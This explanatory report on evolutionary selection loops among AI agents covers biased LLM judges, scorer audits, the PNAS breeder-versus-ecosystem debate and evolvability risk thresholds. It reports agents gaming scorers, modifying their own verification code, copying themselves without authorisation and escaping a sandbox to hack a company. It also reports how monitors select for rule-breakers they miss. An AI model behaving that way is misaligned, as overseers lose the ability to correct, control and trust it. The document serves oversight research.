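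The preference remained after the researchers controlled for human readers' verdicts. Familiarity may explain part of it, since the judge assigned words in same-family answers about twice the probability, on average, that it assigned words in other answers. These models are older, but *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found a similar, modest leniency in Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

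A judge's small preference can add up over many generations. Suppose half of a firm's agents run on the judge's model family and half on another, all equally good. Each agent meets a random opponent, and agents leave copies in proportion to how often they win. If the judge picks its own family in 55% of mixed contests, that family's share rises from 50% to about 73% in ten generations. If all agents run on the same model, a family preference has no effect, although a judge may still favour variants whose wording is most familiar to it.

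A judge and an agent from the same family may also share mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they share a developer or base architecture. A judge may therefore accept an agent's mistake because it would have made the same one. Selection would then remove only the mistakes the judge can recognise and leave the shared ones in the population.

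Style affects verdicts too, and the effect depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Llama and two Gemini models preferred answers padded with filler, Claude preferred the shorter originals, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. A loop could therefore select for longer answers with one judge and shorter ones with another, even if the stated criterion stayed the same.

Style effects are largest in typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. These models cost about 1/37 as much as current language-model judges, which makes them attractive for loops that need thousands of scores. When Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, rewrote the better of two answers in an emotional tone, such as cheerful or angry, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Language-model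 judges from 2026 were less biased overall.

Even the order of the answers can change a judge's verdict. The open-weight judges in *Who Judges Matters* chose the answer shown first 78% of the time, and 55.4% of their verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the order. If a loop always showed such a judge the current agent's answer first, new agents would seldom win. Lukassen and colleagues found that language-model judges from 2026 hardly have this bias, but that all eight typed decision models they tested do.

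### How to audit a scorer

An auditor can start with cases where the right score is already known, including good work, bad work and deliberate cheats. The auditor should mix them in with the ordinary candidates and try each in several versions, with padding, a different tone or the two answers in reverse order. If the scorer catches all of 300 varied cheats, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of cheats like these. This result is little evidence that the scorer would catch new kinds of cheats, so human re-scoring helps there.

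People should re-score the winners, because selection concentrates the errors there. In the example with equal spreads of quality and error, re-scoring the winners would show that their scores are 1.77 too high, whereas re-scoring a random sample of candidates would show an average error of zero and make the scorer seem fine.

A gap between the scorer and the human reviewers doesn't by itself show that the winners are exploiting anything, because luck produces one too. The auditor can separate the two by also running the same scorer on new tasks:

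| Same scorer on new tasks | Human score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Agrees with the lower score | Luck, or a trick tied to the old tasks |
| Stays high | Lower | A trick or bias that works on any task |
| Stays high | Also high | Real quality |

Running the scorer on new tasks can take little compute. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the loop itself used with its 16-question set. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as a typical gain, so an auditor needs several hundred questions to confirm a small improvement.

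Human scores are not perfect either. Awuni and colleagues' two readers agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed people as well as models. For difficult work, the auditor should have several people score each winner without knowing how the scorer rated it.

A judge from another model family gives a cheaper second opinion, and it should remove much of the bias towards the first judge's own family. It is less helpful against mistakes that most models make. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same errors and converted the result into an equivalent number of independent judges:

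$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40).

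Adding more judges doesn't solve this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. Using a different kind of model doesn't help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all of the confident errors of Jev, a typed decision model.

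Combining strong and weak models is more promising. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models. A mixed panel of eleven models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than that of the three leading models alone (93.3%). An auditor may therefore do better to send a case to human review when a small model disagrees than to give the small model a vote.

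Finally, the auditor should check the scorer for drift throughout the run, since a supplier may update the model behind it. The auditor should rescore a fixed set of old answers in each generation, because a change in their scores means the scorer has changed.

An unchanged scorer can also become less reliable as the agents change, and the old answers would not reveal this. For example, when a population becomes more uniform, its agents differ less in quality, so error accounts for more of the difference between their scores. If the spread of quality falls from 1 to 0.5 and the spread of error stays at 1, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates scores 2.80 above the average, but only 0.56 of that is quality. To notice the change, the auditor needs human scores for a fresh sample of current agents.

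### The regress objection

Someone may object that if scorers need auditors, those auditors will need auditors too, and so on without end, so auditing the scorers would only move the problem to the auditors.

The auditor's errors are less dangerous than the scorer's, however, as long as the loop doesn't select on the audit. Suppose a human reviewer's errors are independent of the scorer's and have the same spread as in the first example, which was 1. The winner won because of the scorer's errors, and the reviewer's errors played no part in that, so the reviewer's score for the winner is right on average, at about 1.77, although any single review may be off by a point or more. An auditor can therefore find that the winners are overrated without being more accurate than the scorer.

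This protection disappears if the operators use the audit for selection. If they re-run the loop until the human reviewers approve of a winner, they are selecting for errors in the reviews as well. Hu and Tang tried a rule that chose a rewrite on half of the selection questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs, the rule made no more progress than accepting whichever rewrite scored best, although fresh questions did give a reliable estimate of progress.

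Some chains of checking also end in a fact that takes little judgement to verify, such as whether two circles overlap or whether a customer got a refund. The objection remains strong for work that people cannot assess even with plenty of time. If the same mistake fools both the human reviewer and the scorer, their errors are not independent, and the audit will confirm the wrong score.

### When scorers face selection too

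The answer to the regress objection assumes that selection acts only on the agents being scored, but it may also act on the scoring agents. Suppose a firm has several scoring agents, each in charge of its own group of customer-service agents, and every month it replaces the scoring agent whose group has the lowest average score. One scoring agent is accurate, and its group improves by two points a month. Another adds five points to every score, and its group doesn't improve. After the first month the second group looks better, and the firm may replace the accurate scoring agent.

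The five extra points had no effect on which agents were copied within the group, but they now affect which scorer survives. Over time the firm would select for generous scorers, even though none of them needs to have generosity as a goal. An audit of one scorer against known answers could show that it is generous, but not that the firm's replacement rule was making generous scorers more common.

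Lin and colleagues describe a more extreme version, in which agents can modify every part of a system, including the code that verifies their changes. The system then has no fixed standard for measuring changes. A flaw that weakens verification lets in more flaws, which can weaken it further. Even when a system has a checker, it may not cover the route by which changes arrive. In their tests of Hermes, an open-source framework for self-modifying agents, the security scanner blocked only one of 40 attacks that came through self-modification.

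The simplest protection is to prevent the models being tested from changing the scorer. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests how well models can improve the code around an agent, and it lets them read the test results and the expected answers. It keeps the scorers and the code that combines their scores in a separate framework that the models cannot write to. This prevents tampering, but it doesn't stop a model from looking up benchmark answers online, so *Evo-Bench* also needs controls against that.

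A firm that wants to improve its scorers can judge them by their accuracy on cases that people have scored, instead of by the scores they give. In the customer-service example, the generous scorer would be five points off on every case and would be dropped. The firm would have to replace the cases regularly, because scorers that survive many rounds of testing on the same cases will include some that just got lucky.

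## Who controls copying and replacement

Operators can use a sensible criterion and an accurate scorer to steer a population only while their replacement rule determines which agents are copied. They lose some of that control if agents can copy themselves, or if outsiders can copy agents and run them elsewhere. An overseer therefore also has to check who has the power to create, change and delete agents. In 2026, researchers debated in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) how much depends on this power.

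### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between developers would meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and unequal copying. Evolution usually produces selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or between individuals who can return favours. Hendrycks thought those circumstances unlikely for advanced AI, so he expected selfish and power-seeking systems to spread. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich set out this argument and answer it in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025).

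*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 PNAS paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

Tierra is a digital ecosystem in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody chooses among the programs. Boudry says in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that such systems have produced parasites, parasites of parasites, and arms races, though always inside a sealed environment.

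Auditors can check criteria and scorers only when there is a breeder. Tierra has no stated criterion to read, no scoring agent to test and no manager who could raise the standard for copying. The arithmetic market is an intermediate case, because the experimenters' program controlled all the copying but nobody judged the agents.

### The domestication argument

Boudry and Friederich accept that market competition can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Selection therefore doesn't have to produce selfishness, because the outcome depends on who chooses the parents and what they want.

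Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are a borderline case, since most choose their own mates. Boudry considers present AI systems fully domesticated by this test, because people decide which ones to develop, release and discard. Companies, customers and regulators also mostly want obedient and helpful systems, so he expects selection to favour docility. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that developers select AI for usefulness and that nothing in that process would create a desire to dominate.

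Müller and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code, as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents become parents. He is right about the benchmarks, and the designers also set the rule for picking parents, but the agents decided what to change in their children. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes natural selection from evolution that the evolving system partly directs. An overseer should therefore ask separately who sets the selection criterion, who writes the changes, who can start new copies and who can delete old ones.

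The domestication argument offers auditors only limited reassurance. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. Harm can also occur when the breeders don't intend it. In the token market, the experimenters' program controlled every removal and copy, and accuracy still collapsed. People who control copying can correct a selection loop, but only if they notice that something is wrong.

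### Whether selfishness is the danger

Boudry and Friederich focus their argument on selfish and domineering AI because Hendrycks predicted it. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject this diagnosis in the title of their 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*, "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous". Pilgrim and colleagues cite the article among warnings that AI systems may evolve in uncontrolled ways.

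The market experiment supports separating the two ideas. Some agents kept their costs low while giving useless answers. Pilgrim and colleagues observe that these agents resembled the selfish systems Hendrycks described, although no agent was pursuing its own interest. Breeding the agents for docility would not have made their answers more accurate.

Boudry also objects to calling such traits selfish, but for a different reason. He thinks that when people do the selecting, their purposes already explain the result. If a platform selects chatbots that keep users hooked, the harm comes from the pursuit of profit, as it does when a tobacco company makes cigarettes more addictive. This explanation works less well for the token market, because wrong answers served nobody's purpose.

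### What breeders cannot see

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals gives false reassurance. Breeders selected cows for milk and dogs for their coats, and these traits had little effect on people's ability to control the animals. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could make the systems harder to control.

Boudry replies that people have improved chess programs for decades without making them harder to control. This is weak evidence about agents that might be able to start copies of themselves, such as those with access to a command line and a cloud account, because a chess program can only choose moves. An overseer of such agents could measure traits that affect control, such as whether an agent stops when told to, and check whether agents with those traits leave more or fewer copies.

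Breeding for docility also requires people to recognise it. In the model from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), natural selection favours no alignment at all if human targeting falls below a minimum accuracy. Similarly, a dog breeder who couldn't tell gentle dogs from dangerous ones couldn't breed for gentleness.

After PNAS published Boudry's criticism in July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that even controlled breeding can go wrong. They wrote that evaluation of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning it will examine outward behaviour. This makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for.

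Tests can easily miss such failures. If an agent fails catastrophically once in 10,000 tasks, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 tests will reveal no failures. An auditor would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Once the loop has filled a firm with 1,000 copies of the agent that each do 100 tasks a day, the firm should expect ten failures a day.

Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics or how embryos develop. He agreed that developers will probably see only the surface of future systems and that this is "not without risk".

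His reply shows that people can keep control of a population without understanding how its members work. It doesn't answer the point about rare failures, because breeders could select only on behaviour they saw. Each dog is also slightly different, whereas a firm may run thousands of identical copies of an agent, all with the same flaw.

Müller and colleagues also overstate their case, since auditors can examine an agent's prompt or activations as well as its behaviour. An auditor might find an instruction to skip a check even if it has never caused an accident. Their point about rare failures is therefore a reason to keep auditing individual agents.

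Deception would make breeding even harder, because an agent that understood how people were selecting it might hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent would already need to be selfish to do this, so deception cannot explain how selfishness evolved. They think a Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

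Unwanted behaviour can build up without deceptive intent, however, because penalising the behaviour a detector catches favours the behaviour it misses. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the April paper, argues that imperfect control over reproduction likewise selects most strongly for whatever escapes it.

Suppose 1% of rule-breaking agents are of a kind that a monitor detects and deletes only 50% of the time in each round, while it deletes 90% of the others. After three rounds, that kind makes up 56% of the few rule-breakers left. If copies of the survivors then refill the population in the same proportions, the monitor will catch only about 68% of rule-breakers in the next round. An overseer who saw the number of detections fall might conclude that the agents had become safer.

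### Many breeders, and agents that copy themselves

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and share the result. Müller and colleagues say this looks more like ecology than husbandry, because many users and competitors influence which versions spread. Boudry replies that it is still breeding, but with many breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners bred medieval crops and dogs without a central plan, and their varied tastes led to many kinds of dog. He thinks the same variety of tastes makes it less likely that AI systems will all evolve in one harmful direction.

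Having many breeders helps only if they want different things. If every firm pays for its agents by the token, they all have a reason to keep the agents that write less. With many breeders, no single firm has the records needed to audit the criterion, and none can change it for everyone. A population can therefore be domesticated in Boudry's sense without anyone having the power to correct it.

An agent that can copy itself weakens control further. Müller and colleagues cite two experiments as evidence that this ability already exists. In one, AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and in the other, models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in computers. Müller and colleagues don't attribute these abilities to evolution, but say the abilities make a transition to an ecosystem possible.

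A commenter on Boudry's second essay adds the case of an agent system running on OpenAI models that broke out of its sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The case also shows that agents can escape control without evolving first. Chen and colleagues, who discuss the same incident, say that a record of each step can be useful even when self-evolution did not cause the failure.

Both sides want to prevent self-replicating agents from spreading. Müller and colleagues call for "absolute and complete" centralised human control over AI reproduction. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and agrees that feral ones would be hard to eradicate. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither winning permanently.

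Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about how soon the danger might arise and how much weight to give worst cases. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm, and cites the pollution from fossil fuels burned in place of nuclear power. An overseer can look for a selection loop without settling this dispute, because finding one doesn't commit anyone to banning it.

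### Five properties of an evolving system

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a July letter to PNAS, argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to govern without measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment", which asks whether the system around a model contains a working evolutionary loop. It covers five properties, which can be checked against the arithmetic market:

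| Property | What to look for | Arithmetic market |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or creation of instances | Software that starts new agents | Present: the program creates replacements |
| Inheritance | Prompts, memories, tools, code or weights that persist in later agents | Present: new prompts are rewrites of old ones |
| Variation | Rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or self-modification | Present: a model rewrites each prompt |
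| Selection pressure | Rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, profits or survival | Present: agents can go bankrupt |
| Access to the environment | Browsers, command lines, cloud resources, robots or office systems | Almost none: agents can only submit answers |

The first four properties describe a loop, and the fifth affects how much damage its agents could do and how easily they could escape. The assessment would have flagged the arithmetic market as a selection loop before accuracy fell, even though the agents had no dangerous abilities. It could also catch a loop inside a single deployment. Rana and Singh mention Continual Harness, a system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run.

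The wording of the first property could lead an assessor to miss a loop that a manager runs by hand, because nothing in that loop replicates on its own. The fourth property is also hard to establish from a description of the system, so the assessor needs records of which agents left copies.

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tool libraries, adapters (small sets of added weights), merged models, reward models and deployment settings. Including reward models is useful because changing one can alter selection even when the agents stay the same. The records would also help with repairs, because an auditor who finds a dangerous instruction in one agent could look up which other agents may have inherited it. To measure selection, though, developers must also log each agent's traits.

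Rana and Singh would then tie release to explicit thresholds. Agents could not acquire cloud resources on their own or deploy themselves without supervision. Developers would have to sign each variant, be able to revoke it, run it in a sandbox and keep independent logs of its high-risk actions. They would also have to plan shutdown tests in advance and run them in conditions unlike the agent's training.

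These thresholds would help keep copying under human control, but they would not stop a controlled loop from drifting. The token market could have met them and still lost its accuracy, since its agents could not acquire resources or deploy themselves. The letter presents no data and reports no trial of the assessment, so it is unclear how consistently two assessors would judge the same system.

### Checks at each update

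An assessment made before release can quickly go out of date if agents keep changing. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how much less safe some agents became as they improved themselves. In one experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on software repairs and saved the strategies it had learned. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code.

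The agent refused 99.4% of the requests before it had these notes and 54.4% with the notes in its context. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights stayed the same, so an audit of the model alone would have missed the change.

Shao and colleagues also gave seven then-leading models records of past cases and feedback in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned good feedback before but harmed the user or the business. One agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

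Safety also fell when models trained on tasks they had generated themselves. Shao and colleagues tested two of these models every ten steps over 200 training steps and found a clear downward trend.

These experiments show that useful updates can reduce safety even without an attacker, and a selection loop could then spread those harmful changes. Most of the experiments studied a single agent or model changing itself, so they don't show what selection does to a population.

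Chen and colleagues, whose survey draws on 683 papers, treat every update as a safety decision. They recommend checking what a change will allow an agent to do before the agent adopts it. The system can then accept, revise, reject or quarantine the update. They recommend a second check when the agent reuses stored information, because what was harmless in one setting may be dangerous in another. For example, a note about a customer's preference should not later count as permission to make a payment.

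There appears to be little evidence on how to repair an agent's descendants after a harmful update, or on whether the problem returns once the system starts changing again. Deleting the first faulty agent is not enough if its descendants have inherited the fault. Developers would have to trace those descendants, correct or remove them, and test the population again after several more generations.

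Checks at each update can still miss gradual drift. If a rule lets each new agent be up to one percentage point less accurate than its parent, accuracy could fall thirty points over thirty updates without breaking the rule. Operators should also compare each agent with a fixed baseline, or set a minimum standard that every parent must meet.

A population can change when no agent is updated, as in the example of agents that skip safety checks, so reviewing changes to agents would not catch every shift in the population. Operators would also have to review decisions about copying and be able to stop a flagged agent from being copied.

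### Laws, standards and company frameworks

There is no clear evidence that any law, standard or company safety framework in force in late 2026 includes a check for selection loops, but there is too little evidence to rule it out. The most direct statement comes from Rana and Singh, who say that many current frameworks focus mainly on intended use, model capability, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. They cite the EU's AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

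Rana and Singh consider these measures necessary but say the measures alone don't identify when a system has become a population of persistent agents that can be modified and selected. Their letter doesn't analyse individual provisions or discuss AI companies' own safety frameworks.

Existing duties could catch some of the effects of a loop. Monitoring after release would reveal a fall in accuracy if the firm measured accuracy, and human oversight could give someone the authority to stop the copying. But a rule that required a new assessment only when a developer introduced or modified an agent would not apply when an already approved variant just became more common.
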